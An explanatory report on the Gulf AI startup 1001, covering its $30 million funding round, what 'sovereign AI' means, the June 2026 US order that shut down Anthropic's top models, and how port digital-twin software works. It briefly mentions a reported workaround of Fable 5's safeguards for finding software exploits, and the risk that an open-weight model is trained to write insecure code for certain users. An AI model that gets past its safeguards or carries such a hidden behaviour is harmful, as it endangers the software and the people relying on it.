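# 1001's $30 million funding round and its plan for sovereign AI in the Gulf

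## The company and the $30 million round

1001, also known as 1001 AI, is a startup based in the Gulf and London. It builds artificial intelligence (AI) software for organisations that run airports, ports, energy facilities and other large physical operations. The company says its software is added to a customer's existing computer systems and uses their data to keep a live model of the whole operation. It says the software then uses that model to recommend the next action or carry it out. 1001 calls its systems "sovereign", meaning roughly that people in the customer's country build, own and govern them. Bilal Abu-Ghazaleh, who previously worked at the US data company Scale AI, founded 1001 in 2025 and is its chief executive.

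On 30 June 2026 the company announced that it had raised $30 million in a round led by Lux Capital, a US venture capital firm. Sanabil Investments, an arm of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested in 1001 for the first time, as did Hanabi and 9Yards. 1001 also said in its press release that existing backers had increased their commitments: the US venture firm General Catalyst, the investment firm CIV, and Chris Ré, an AI researcher at Stanford University. Wamda's *1001 closes $30 million Series A to build sovereign AI in GCC* reproduces the release in full.

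Several angel investors also put their own money into the round. The best known are Karim Atiyeh, co-founder of the corporate-card company Ramp; Kareem Amin, co-founder of the sales-software company Clay; and Russell Kaplan, president of Cognition, which makes AI software that writes code. 1001 also named Shayan Shafii, Daniel Garber and Junaid Hussain.

The "GCC" in the announcement is the Gulf Cooperation Council, a political and economic bloc made up of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. These countries handle a significant share of the world's oil flows, container traffic and international aviation, which Abu-Ghazaleh gives as the reason for building the company there.

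### How the round worked and who is behind it

A startup like 1001 usually pays for its early years by selling new shares to investors in stages. The seed round is normally the first sizeable sale, when the company typically has founders and an idea but little or no revenue. It funds building a first version of the product and finding the first customers. The next stage, Series A, is usually the first large round, and investors generally want some sign that the product works or that customers want it. These names are conventions with no legal definition, and no fixed amount separates the stages. In each round, a lead investor typically negotiates the price and main terms, and the others join on much the same terms.

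Lux Capital, which led the Series A, had also jointly led 1001's seed round in October 2025 with CIV and General Catalyst. This makes the Series A somewhat weaker as outside evidence of the company's worth than a round priced by a new investor. An existing shareholder knows the company better, but it also has an interest in the value of the shares it already holds. The three new investors in the round partly address this concern, since they accepted the terms with no earlier investment to protect.

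1001's law firm also confirmed the deal, a day after the announcement. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises 1001 AI on US$30 Million Series A* (2026) gives the same amount and lead investor but lists only General Catalyst, CIV and Ré as participants, leaving out the three newcomers. The two accounts do not really conflict. The news outlet Semafor, which interviewed Abu-Ghazaleh about the round, listed Sanabil, Hanabi and 9Yards among the investors, and 1001 names all three as backers in later job advertisements.

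Sanabil is the new investor that matters most to 1001's plans. It is a Riyadh-based joint-stock company wholly owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi cabinet set it up in 2008, according to Saudipedia's *Sanabil Investments*. Sanabil commits about $3 billion a year to private investments in young companies, growing ones and small buyouts, according to PIF's *Saudi Arabian Investment Company (Sanabil Investments)*. The whole of 1001's round equals 1% of that, and Sanabil supplied only an unknown part of it. The investment is therefore small by Sanabil's standards and does not signal a major commitment by the Saudi state. It is still a change for 1001, because the Gulf names among its seed investors were individuals, and Sanabil is the first state-owned investor from the region on its published list of backers.

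CIV, one of the returning investors, is an investment firm in Venice Beach, California. When it launched, it announced that its first fund had closed with more than $210 million in commitments. The firm invests in companies and also starts its own; it co-founded The Nuclear Company, which plans fleets of nuclear reactors. Its short name is easy to confuse with others, but F4 Fund's investor database lists 1001's Series A in the same record as CIV's investments in The Nuclear Company and Senra, a maker of wire harnesses. CIV named both companies in its launch announcement, so this is the same firm. 1001 is a slightly unusual choice for CIV, which presented its first fund as a bet on rebuilding American industry.

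By the time the money arrived, Iran had attacked Gulf countries in the 2026 war, and the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's trade leaves by sea, had become an obvious weak point. Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that the war had "zero impact" on the fundraising talks. He argued that it had even helped demand, because more firms were looking for ways to use AI to build new supply chains and cut costs. As a founder who has just raised money, he has every reason to say this, but Semafor also found that investment funds and startups across the region had so far kept raising money despite the war, which makes his claim about the talks easy to believe.

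### From Scale AI to the seed round

Abu-Ghazaleh comes from Amman, Jordan, and studied in the United States, according to World Ports' *Scale AI Veteran Bilal Abu-Ghazaleh Launches 1001 With $9 Million* (2025), a reprint of an article from the financial news site Benzinga. He then worked at Hive AI, a US company that sells AI models for jobs such as screening online content, before moving to Scale AI, which mainly prepares and labels the data from which AI models learn. There he led operations for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, according to Digital Watch's *Startup raises $9m to orchestrate Gulf digital infrastructure*. The job was as much about running large operations as about research, and 1001's interest in scheduling, bottlenecks and resource allocation is probably a continuation of it.

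He left Scale in 2025, the year its ownership changed. In June, O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Meta was buying 49% of Scale and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new team working on "superintelligence". 1001 was about two months old when it announced its seed round on 20 October, which puts its founding around August. Meta's deal may well have caused his departure, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.

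The seed round raised $9 million. Besides the three lead firms and Ré, the investors were Amjad Masad, founder of the coding platform Replit; Amira Sajwani of the Dubai property developer DAMAC; Khalid Bin Bader Al Saud of RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture firm; and Hisham Al-Falih of the financial technology company Lean Technologies. The release, reprinted in Wamda's *1001 AI closes $9 million seed round to accelerate GCC landing*, does not mention sovereignty. 1001 was then offering an "AI-native operating system" that would automate decisions in aviation, logistics, construction, and oil and gas, with little human intervention. The company presented this as a way to reduce waste. Abu-Ghazaleh estimated that inefficiencies in airports, ports, construction, and oil and gas cost the Gulf more than $10 billion a year, but he published no method for the estimate.

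1001 also said in the release that it planned to launch its first customer deployment by the end of 2025, starting with construction. The plan had some basis, since the company was then in talks with large, unnamed construction firms in the Gulf, according to PYMNTS's *1001 AI Raises $9 Million For Critical Industry AI Projects*. But there appears to be no public confirmation from 1001 or a customer that the deployment took place. Eight months later, the sectors 1001 listed for the Series A no longer included construction. They were aviation, ports and logistics, energy, industrials and manufacturing.

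1001 may have left construction off the list because its talks with construction firms came to nothing, or because it found better business elsewhere. A project may also have gone ahead under a confidentiality agreement, which would be normal for a large contractor. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the June release offered the list only as examples and claimed that 1001's systems suit any costly operational problem in physical infrastructure. API Evangelist's *1001 AI*, an independent profile drawn from public information, still included construction among the company's sectors in October 2026. It seems most likely that construction is no longer a leading part of the plan, and the promised deployment remains unconfirmed.

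### Where the money is going

In June, 1001 said it would use the $30 million to enlarge its team, especially in engineering, and to build up its sales and commercial presence in the main GCC markets. Latham & Watkins said the money would go toward growing the engineering, operations and deployment teams.

On the first day of Abu Dhabi Finance Week, Abu-Ghazaleh told the business channel Asharq Bloomberg that 1001 had spent none of the $30 million and that most of the $9 million from its seed round was still available. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah published an account of the interview, *"1001" للذكاء الاصطناعي تستكشف فرص التعاون مع "هيوماين" السعودية* (2026), on 8 December.

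1001 did not need the Series A to survive. If more than half of the seed money remained, the company had used less than $4.5 million in its roughly sixteen months of existence, or under $300,000 a month, net of any customer payments. At that rate, its remaining cash of at least $34.5 million, including the new round, would last more than ten years.

The reason for the slow spending is harder to judge. Customers may already be covering much of the cost of the work, which would be an excellent sign for such a young company, or the team may still be small, with few projects under way. Either could explain the bank balance, and 1001 has published neither its revenue nor the size of its staff. In the summer, 1001 AI's *Deployment Lead* (2026) advertised a post in Dubai, and its *Machine Learning Engineer* (2026) advertised one in Doha or London. The seed money could easily have paid for a handful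 of such posts.

Abu-Ghazaleh's priorities in December were similar to those in June. Most of the funding is for recruiting skilled people, both those already in the region and those he hopes to persuade to return. (The Arabic could refer to people who once worked in the region or to former employees of 1001, but the first is much more likely for such a young company.) The rest is for tokens, the small units of text that AI providers usually charge by, which 1001 buys to speed up its own development work. Tokens could hardly have been a software company's second-largest expense a few years ago, but AI models now write much of the code that such companies produce.

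The company is concentrating on three of the six GCC countries (Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar), where Abu-Ghazaleh sees similar levels of demand. It is adding staff in Saudi Arabia, where it is also exploring work with Humain, a state-backed AI company. He described demand from aviation, ports and logistics as strong, and also mentioned manufacturers and government bodies. Al-Eqtisadiah's account of his answer does not mention energy, one of the sectors in the June release, but the short article may simply have left it out.

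1001 plans to enter new markets and sectors in 2027, starting with the rest of the Arab world and then other regions. In the summer, Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that expansion beyond the Gulf could begin within twelve months. The two statements are compatible, since a first contract in Egypt or Jordan, for example, would fit both. However, customers in Europe, Asia or America now seem further off than the earlier remark might have implied.

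### What 1001 has not disclosed

The most important missing figure is the valuation, the price investors put on the company, which Abu-Ghazaleh declined to give Semafor. Without it, outsiders can't work out what share of 1001 the investors bought. If all of the $30 million went into new shares, their combined stake is $30 million divided by the company's value after the investment. They would hold 25% at a valuation of $120 million and 10% at $300 million. Both valuations are illustrations, and no public evidence favours either.

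1001 has also not published each investor's shareholding or contribution, or any board seats or special voting rights that came with the shares. These details determine who has a say over the company, which matters more for 1001 than for most startups of its size because it sells local control of critical systems.

1001 has given no revenue figure and has not named a customer, though there are indirect signs that it has customers. In its two summer job advertisements, it described work inside government and large enterprises in the present tense. Latham & Watkins referred to the company deepening its work in "mission-critical environments", which implies that such work had already begun. But Semafor wrote at the time of the round that 1001 "plans to work with" the Gulf's airlines, port operators and shipping companies. These descriptions would fit a company with a few early projects that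 it is not free to discuss, or one whose projects are mostly trials. The difference between a trial and a paid contract in daily use matters a lot because 1001 has told its customers that it offers more than pilots.

Technical information is just as scarce. API Evangelist, which rates companies on the software interfaces and documentation they make public, found no public interface or developer documentation for 1001 and gave it 9.4 points out of 100. The score doesn't measure the quality of the product, and companies that install private systems for a few large clients often publish nothing of this kind. Without public documentation, anyone who wants to know how the software works has to rely on the company's general descriptions, its job advertisements, and what engineers know about similar systems.

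## What "sovereign AI" means and who could switch it off

1001 promises customers that nobody abroad can turn off its software. In its June release on Wamda, the company said that local ownership leaves customers in full control of critical infrastructure. It calls this "sovereign AI", but the term has no agreed meaning, and the promise is much harder to keep under some definitions than others.

### What the term covers

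The strictest common definition of sovereign AI is that a country should control its AI models, computing infrastructure and data, and should not depend on systems that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that European officials use the term this way.

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution in Washington, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define AI sovereignty less strictly, as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. They state explicitly that this does not mean self-sufficiency. The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026) moves further from self-sufficiency by including "trusted international collaboration" in its definition, alongside local investment.

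Suppose a Saudi port runs an American AI model on American chips in a data centre in Jeddah, and has a second model tested and ready. The port is dependent under the strict definition, because the US government could withdraw the model and stop the supply of chips. Tanner and colleagues could count the arrangement as fairly sovereign, because the port has a real choice. Under the Forum's definition, much depends on whether the United States is a trusted partner.

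Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country can achieve the strict version of sovereign AI, because a few companies and countries dominate the supply of minerals, chips, networks and models. Brookings takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if governments tried to do without foreign suppliers. But the conclusion is hard to dispute, because even the largest economies buy some of these things abroad.

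1001 uses the word to describe control by its customers, whereas all three definitions are about countries. An airport could fully control its planning software in a country with no AI industry. The two kinds of control can also conflict, because a government could increase national control by taking decisions away from the airport.

Three other things are often mistaken for sovereign AI. The most common is data residency, which means only that the data stay on computers inside the country. McKinsey's *European Sovereign AI* (2026), a set of conference slides, applies four questions to infrastructure, models and applications: where the system is, who runs it, whose law applies and who owns the technology. Data residency covers only the first. The US CLOUD Act, for example, lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad.

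A nationally trained model is another partial answer. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM and Qatar has Fanar, both built mainly for Arabic. No foreign company can withdraw a model that the country owns, and such a model may handle the local language better than an imported one. But it still needs chips to run on, and it may be of little use to a port that wants to reassign berths.

Local ownership of a company determines who receives the profits and appoints the directors. A wholly Saudi-owned firm that resold access to an American model would still lose its service as soon as the American supplier cut off access.

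The Gulf's governments have put most of their effort into data centres and models. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes the main state-backed companies: G42 and the investment firm MGX in Abu Dhabi, Humain in Saudi Arabia, and Qai, which Qatar launched in December 2025. The largest project is probably Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Nvidia and others. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating before the end of 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). 1001 builds applications that could run in such data centres, so it is more a potential tenant of these companies than a competitor. However, G42 also works on applications through its subsidiary Presight, which already builds AI for the operations of Abu Dhabi's national oil company.

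### The "kill switch" argument

1001's case for local control rests on three premises:

1. Airports, ports and energy systems will come to depend on AI.
2. A foreign supplier or government can withdraw that AI.
3. Local control removes the risk.

The first is a reasonable forecast. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, has identified 442 uses for AI in its operations and put more than 200 into practice, according to Alexander. But a company can use a tool without depending on it. If its AI stops, an airport that can go back to planning by hand within the hour loses some efficiency, while one that has let its experienced planners go is in serious trouble. In *How AI Supports Real-Time Decision-Making in Saudi Arabia's Airports and Ports*, an interview with the London-based Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Abu-Ghazaleh argues that once a system's recommendations influence how an airport or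 port runs, the system has become part of the operation and its failure is a crisis.

The second premise was tested in June 2026, when the US government used export controls against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

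Customers around the world lost the models less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply at 9:57 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm.

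tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reported that developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi were among them. In Britain, member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable 5. Older Claude models kept working everywhere, and Willison's error message recommended one of them, Opus 4.8.

The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic disagreed with the decision, saying that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The disagreement is worrying for customers abroad because Anthropic had to stop serving its customers even though it wanted to continue.

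*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the order. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

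The department was stretching both. It had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. It was also using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. The department often sends companies private letters requiring licences, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but it normally names specific buyers, mostly in China.

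An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The argument looks strong, but it would offer an operator little reassurance, because a court case takes months and the models became unavailable within an evening.

On 26 June, the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This detail of the episode best supports 1001's argument, because Washington restored access first to American organisations of the kind that 1001 wants as customers in the Gulf. The department ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online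 after a two-week government standoff* (2026). 1001 announced its funding on the day the order ended, but that looks like coincidence, since a round of this size usually takes longer than eighteen days to negotiate.

The second premise is therefore true, and it no longer rests on speculation about what a government might do. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about this dependence "but never really felt" it. But the practical damage was limited. Software that was set up to use only Fable 5 stopped working, while software that could switch to an older model would have kept running with somewhat weaker answers. Many jobs in a port or airport probably don't need the most advanced model.

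It could also happen again, under terms that customers cannot read. In August the US administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress.

### What local control would have to cover

The third premise is the weakest. An AI system can fail if any essential part becomes unavailable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a country may seek sovereignty over some parts while depending on foreign providers for others. The table applies this to a system like 1001's. Its times are rough estimates, although events in 2026 provide real cases for the model and the data centre.

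| Layer | Who could stop it | How fast | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, by refusing export licences | New deliveries at once; installed chips keep working | Less advanced chips, or Chinese ones at a political cost |
| Data centre | Its owner, the local government, a power failure or an attack | Minutes | A second site, if it is already running |
| Cloud service | The provider or its home government | Hours | Another cloud or the customer's own servers, after weeks or months of work |
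| AI model | The supplier or its government, if the model runs on the supplier's computers | Hours | Another model, after testing |
| Application code | 1001, if it hosts the software or controls the licence | Hours to months | The customer's own copy, with people who understand it |
| Data | The operator, or the suppliers of its older systems | Minutes | Backups and manual entry, which soon fall behind |
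| Engineers | 1001, the immigration authorities or the engineers themselves | Days to months | Trained local staff |
| Shareholders | A majority, or holders of special rights | Usually months | New investors |
| Governing law | Governments and courts with power over 1001 or its suppliers | Hours to years | New suppliers or a new legal structure, both slow |

Chips are the layer the Gulf controls least. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and the US government decides who may import them. Washington granted G42 and Humain their first licences for Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips only in November 2025. According to Alexander, bilateral agreements also require the Gulf to use these chips in data centres that American companies operate. If Washington refused further licences, existing chips would keep running, so customers would have time to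 adjust. 1001 also needs fewer AI chips than a company that trains large language models. 1001 AI's *Machine Learning Infrastructure Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for a job in Doha, describes running models on AI chips and on ordinary processors, which are far easier to obtain.

A cloud service can stop much faster. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds, but *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that the big American suppliers' sovereignty products often change how a customer depends on them without ending that dependence. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys so that it cannot read their data. This protects secrecy but does nothing to keep the service running, which matters most to an airport in the middle of a disruption.

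Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such commitments as an admission that the US government still has power over these clouds. The promises are limited to Europe, so they would not help a customer in the Gulf.

1001 seems willing to work with any of these arrangements. Its Doha advertisement asks for experience with the Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud, though this proves little by itself, since most experienced infrastructure engineers have used at least one of them. 1001 AI's *Senior Applied AI Engineer* (2026) says that the engineer will install software on-premises (on computers at the customer's own site), in a "sovereign cloud", and in hybrid environments that combine on-premises computers with an outside cloud. Most likely, each customer chooses how much independence it wants. If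 so, a 1001 system can be sovereign but need not be, and some may be much less sovereign than others.

The company has not published which AI models it uses. The infrastructure advertisement lists tools such as vLLM and Triton, which engineers use to run models on computers they control, so the company probably hosts at least some models itself. It also wants people who know LangChain and similar tools for connecting software to language models, including models that run on a foreign supplier's computers. One system could use both kinds of model. For example, a port might get its arrival forecasts from a small model on its own servers and its written explanations from a large model abroad. Losing the large model would be inconvenient, but much less serious than losing the small one.

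1001's own programmers also rely on outside AI providers, so a repeat of the June order could slow their work. It would not by itself stop software already running at a customer's site.

For the application code, the potential foreign supplier is 1001. If an airport has a full copy of the source code and the right to change it, it can keep using and maintaining the software even if 1001 goes bankrupt or is sold. If it has only a licence, or if the software runs on 1001's computers, it depends on 1001 much as Anthropic's customers depended on Anthropic. "Owned locally" could describe either arrangement, and 1001 has not published its contract terms. A common compromise is to deposit the code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier fails.

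In its infrastructure job advertisement, 1001 seeks an engineer to build "multi-tenant serving" for its government and business customers, which means that several users share the same running software. Those users may only be departments within one organisation. But if several customers share a platform that 1001 operates, a fault or legal order affecting that platform could affect them all at once, which would be hard to reconcile with full local control.

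Even the data layer, which looks the easiest to keep at home because the operator already has the data, can depend on other countries. 1001's software needs fresh data from the customer's existing systems for warehouses, maintenance, customs and so on, and many of these systems come from foreign companies. If one stops supplying data, the AI still runs but uses outdated information.

Engineers are harder to keep. Foreigners make up most of the skilled workforce in much of the Gulf, and technology recruiters reported a sharp fall in both vacancies and applications after the war with Iran began, according to Alexander. 1001's London office lets it hire people who don't want to move, but some of the knowledge a Gulf customer needs in an emergency may therefore be in Britain. Keeping the expertise in Saudi Arabia with Saudi engineers is still a goal, and Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that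 it will be one measure of the country's success.

1001's American lead investor, Lux Capital, is probably one of the smaller problems, because shareholders cannot normally switch off a customer's software. They can vote to sell the company or change its strategy, but 1001 has not disclosed the voting rights that determine how much say Lux has. A sale or change of strategy would also take time, so a customer could protect itself in the contract, for instance with a right to take over the code if control of 1001 changes.

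Who could switch off an AI system depends more on the law that applies to its parts than on the nationality of the company's owners. US export controls generally still apply to a product after it leaves the country, so American chips in a Riyadh data centre would remain subject to them even if Saudis owned every share in 1001. The company's presence in London also gives British authorities some power over its staff and business there.

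A supplier based in the Gulf can still be foreign to its customer. 1001 speaks of the GCC as one home market, but the bloc's members have no common AI programme and sometimes fall out. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut off trade and transport links with Qatar, and the dispute lasted until January 2021. A Saudi port whose software depended on engineers in Doha could have lost their support. To be sovereign for each customer, 1001 would need staff and computers in each country, which would cost far more than serving the region from one or two offices.

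The third premise is false as it stands. Local control can remove some ways of switching a system off from abroad, especially through the model and the cloud, but it leaves others, especially through chips. It also gives more power to whoever is in charge at home. Tanner and colleagues warn that governments can use sovereign systems as tools of digital authoritarianism. 1001 needs only the weaker premise that local control makes a sudden shutdown from abroad less likely and gives the operator more time to respond. Those benefits are still worth paying for, though how much they are worth depends on the operator.

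### Would open-weight models solve the problem?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a fairly good remedy for the model layer. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Nobody can withdraw a copy on a port's own server that way. A government can prevent the release of the next version, but the port keeps the one it has. For this reason, Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-source AI as a way for countries to widen their choices without losing access to advanced technology.

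With this remedy, the port, or 1001 on its behalf, has to provide the computers, install security updates and test each new version. Open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, though this may hardly matter for scheduling cranes or explaining a delay. Wachter made a similar argument about Europe, questioning whether a difference of a few percentage points in capability justifies the cost of an all-out race.

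A more serious objection is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Part of the worry is security. Engineers cannot read a model's parameters as they read ordinary code, so they cannot rule out that its developer trained it to misbehave in rare cases, such as by writing insecure code for certain users. Running the model on a computer with no outside connection stops it from sending data abroad but does not make its recommendations trustworthy. The same concern applies to American models, although a Gulf government that relies on the United States for its defence may reasonably judge the risks differently.

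Using a Chinese model also carries a political risk. The Gulf needs American chips, and US officials have worried for years that China might gain access to them through the region. G42 removed Chinese hardware from its data centres and sold its holdings in Chinese companies to work with American firms, and even then the most advanced chips took years to arrive. A Gulf airport that ran a Chinese model might therefore protect itself against losing access to American models but make the US more likely to restrict its supply of chips. The risk is probably small for a single company's scheduling software, but it would be larger for a national programme.

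Operators could use an open-weight model as their main model or keep one as a reserve. Nvidia publishes a family of them called Nemotron, the French company Mistral has released several, and the Gulf has its own. For most of 1001's likely customers, a properly tested reserve would be better protection than a rule against foreign models.

### Local hosting under fire

The June order tested dependence on a foreign model. Three months earlier, the war with Iran had tested the opposite arrangement, keeping computers close to their users.

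On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a third site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Alexander counts only one direct hit, in Dubai, but AWS is the better source because it owns the equipment.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres separated so that one can survive when another fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, so a customer that had followed the usual advice and kept its software in two zones could have lost both. Banks, payment platforms and consumer services across the region had outages. AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to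 Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. It later advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East.

These were American data centres in the Gulf, so they offered data residency without local ownership. Iran said it considered them legitimate targets because the US military ran AI systems on AWS. A Saudi or Emirati company's data centre might have been a less attractive target. But Iran also attacked airports and energy facilities during the war, so local ownership would have done little to protect the on-premises computers that 1001's customers would put there.

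How much this matters depends on the operator. If an attack closes an airport, the airport has few flights to schedule, so losing the scheduling software on the same site is a secondary problem. But an airline or logistics company still has aircraft or trucks elsewhere, and it needs its planning system most when one of its sites is hit.

Abu-Ghazaleh accepts the general point. He told Asharq Al-Awsat that running a system locally does not automatically make it resilient. He distinguishes sovereignty, which addresses foreign control by keeping data, models and infrastructure under national jurisdiction, from resilience, which addresses dependence on any single component, site or supplier, including a domestic one. In his view, "local control without redundancy and alternatives is fragile", and alternatives without control leave an operator exposed.

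His answer is to avoid tying a system to one model, supplier or location. It should be able to run both in the cloud and on the customer's premises, and its parts should be separate enough for one to fail without stopping the rest. Brause and Mulani draw the same distinction for whole countries in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, scoring autonomy separately from the ability to keep going after a shock. They classify Saudi Arabia and the UAE as partially sovereign.

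This is sensible engineering, but it is difficult and costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Two models can answer the same question differently, so operators have to test the reserve model on their own problems before they need it, and again whenever either model changes. A second site needs its own computers, a continuously updated copy of the data and staff who know how to switch over.

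Sovereignty and resilience can also conflict. In a regional war, a backup is safest far away, but a strict data residency rule forbids sending it abroad. Saudi Arabia can largely avoid the problem by putting a second site on the Red Sea coast, far from Iran, but Bahrain and Qatar are too small for that. One solution is the "digital embassy", which G42 already offers to other countries and which lets a government store its data abroad while keeping legal authority over it. A Gulf state could set one up in a friendly country, though it would have to trust its host.

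An operator can check much of this before relying on the software by disconnecting the system from the internet for a week, then blocking the main model, then shutting down one site, and recording what still works each time. 1001 has not published the results of any such test.

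## How software builds a live model of an airport or port

1001's software reads data from the programs a port already uses to plan berths or move containers, joins the data into one description of the operation, and adds a layer on top for making decisions. It doesn't replace those programs. In its seed-round release on Wamda, 1001 called the product an "AI-native operating system", which is a metaphor. An ordinary operating system such as Windows runs a computer by sharing out its memory and processor time among programs, and 1001's software doesn't do that. The two are similar in one way, since several applications can share 1001's layer once it exists.

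In its June release, also on Wamda, 1001 says its model covers "every asset, process, dependency and constraint". This must be an exaggeration, because no model of a port contains everything, and a useful one needs only what affects the decisions it supports.

Abu-Ghazaleh argues for such a layer because the hardest problems in airports and ports "are coordination problems", as he told Asharq Al-Awsat. None of an operator's separate systems covers the whole operation. He is selling a product to fix this, but independent research supports his description of the problem. Klar, Fredriksson and Angelakis (2023), in *Digital Twins for Ports*, found that the many organisations in a port usually use information systems that have little or no connection to each other, so each organisation struggles to predict when a ship will arrive and what resources it will need.

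1001 does not appear to have published a paper on its architecture, and its seven job advertisements from July and August 2026 cover the work but not the system's design. The steps below therefore describe how engineers generally build such systems, and 1001's method may differ.

### A late ship, step by step

Suppose a container ship called the Noor is due at berth 4 at 14:00. Crane 7 will need five hours to unload it, and a truck has a slot at 17:00 to collect one of the containers. In the morning, the ship's agent reports that the Noor will be four hours late. Five systems now hold part of the picture:

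| System | What it records |
|---|---|
| Vessel schedule | The Noor will arrive at 18:00 |
| Berth plan | Another ship needs berth 4 at 22:00 |
| Terminal operating system | Crane 7 needs five hours to unload the Noor, and will reach the truck's container after two and a half |
| Maintenance system | Crane 7 goes out of service at 20:00 until the next morning |
| Gate system | The truck will come at 17:00 |

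Every record is correct, but the plan no longer works. The truck will arrive an hour before the ship. The crane will stop two hours into a five-hour job, and the Noor will still be at the berth when the next ship needs the berth. The least obvious problem is that the container would now come off at 20:30, half an hour after the crane stops. A clerk who knew only about the delay might move the truck's slot to 21:00, and the driver would still leave without the container.

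To find these problems automatically, engineers first have to connect the systems. Newer software usually lets other programs request data through an interface, while older software may only export a file every night. Hakimi, Khaled and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Digital Twin Modeling Method for Container Terminal Port*, connected a terminal operating system and a gate system, which together supplied container moves, equipment positions, and data on ships, trains and trucks.

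Getting the data is often easier than understanding it. A column labelled "ETA" might mean arrival at the outer anchorage in one system and arrival at the berth in another, and the two times can be hours apart. In its advertisement for a deployment lead, 1001 AI asks for someone comfortable reading data schemas, which describe how a database is organised. 1001 AI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026) warns applicants to expect "legacy systems, and messy data".

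Abu-Ghazaleh argues that Saudi Arabia can avoid much of this trouble at new sites, such as King Salman International Airport, by including the layer in the design from the start. He is probably right about the airport's own equipment, because the operator can require live data feeds in its contracts with suppliers. But a new airport still has to exchange data with airlines and government bodies whose systems may be decades old.

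Next, the software has to match records that describe the same ship, truck or person, a task called entity resolution. Large merchant ships are fairly easy to match because each keeps the same international identification number when its name or flag changes. Trucks and crews are harder because the gate may record a truck by its number plate while the haulage company uses its own fleet number, and an Arabic name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters.

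Large language models can do this matching without training examples, but they cost hundreds of dollars per million pairs of records, according to *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026). Two systems with 10,000 records each have 100 million possible pairs, and comparing them all would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so engineers first rule out the pairs that obviously don't match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* describes a way to cut the cost further. People write the matching rules in a readable document, a language model uses the document to label some pairs, and engineers use those labels to train a much cheaper model. Auditors can also read the document to see why the software merged two records.

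The software can then represent the operation as linked objects. The Noor is an object with properties, such as its length and expected arrival time. It is linked to berth 4 and to its containers, one of which is linked to the truck. Tasks can be objects too. If the unloading job is linked to crane 7, and crane 7 is linked to its maintenance appointment, a program that follows the links will find the clash at 20:00. The program can do this without AI, as long as the data is in one place and correctly linked.

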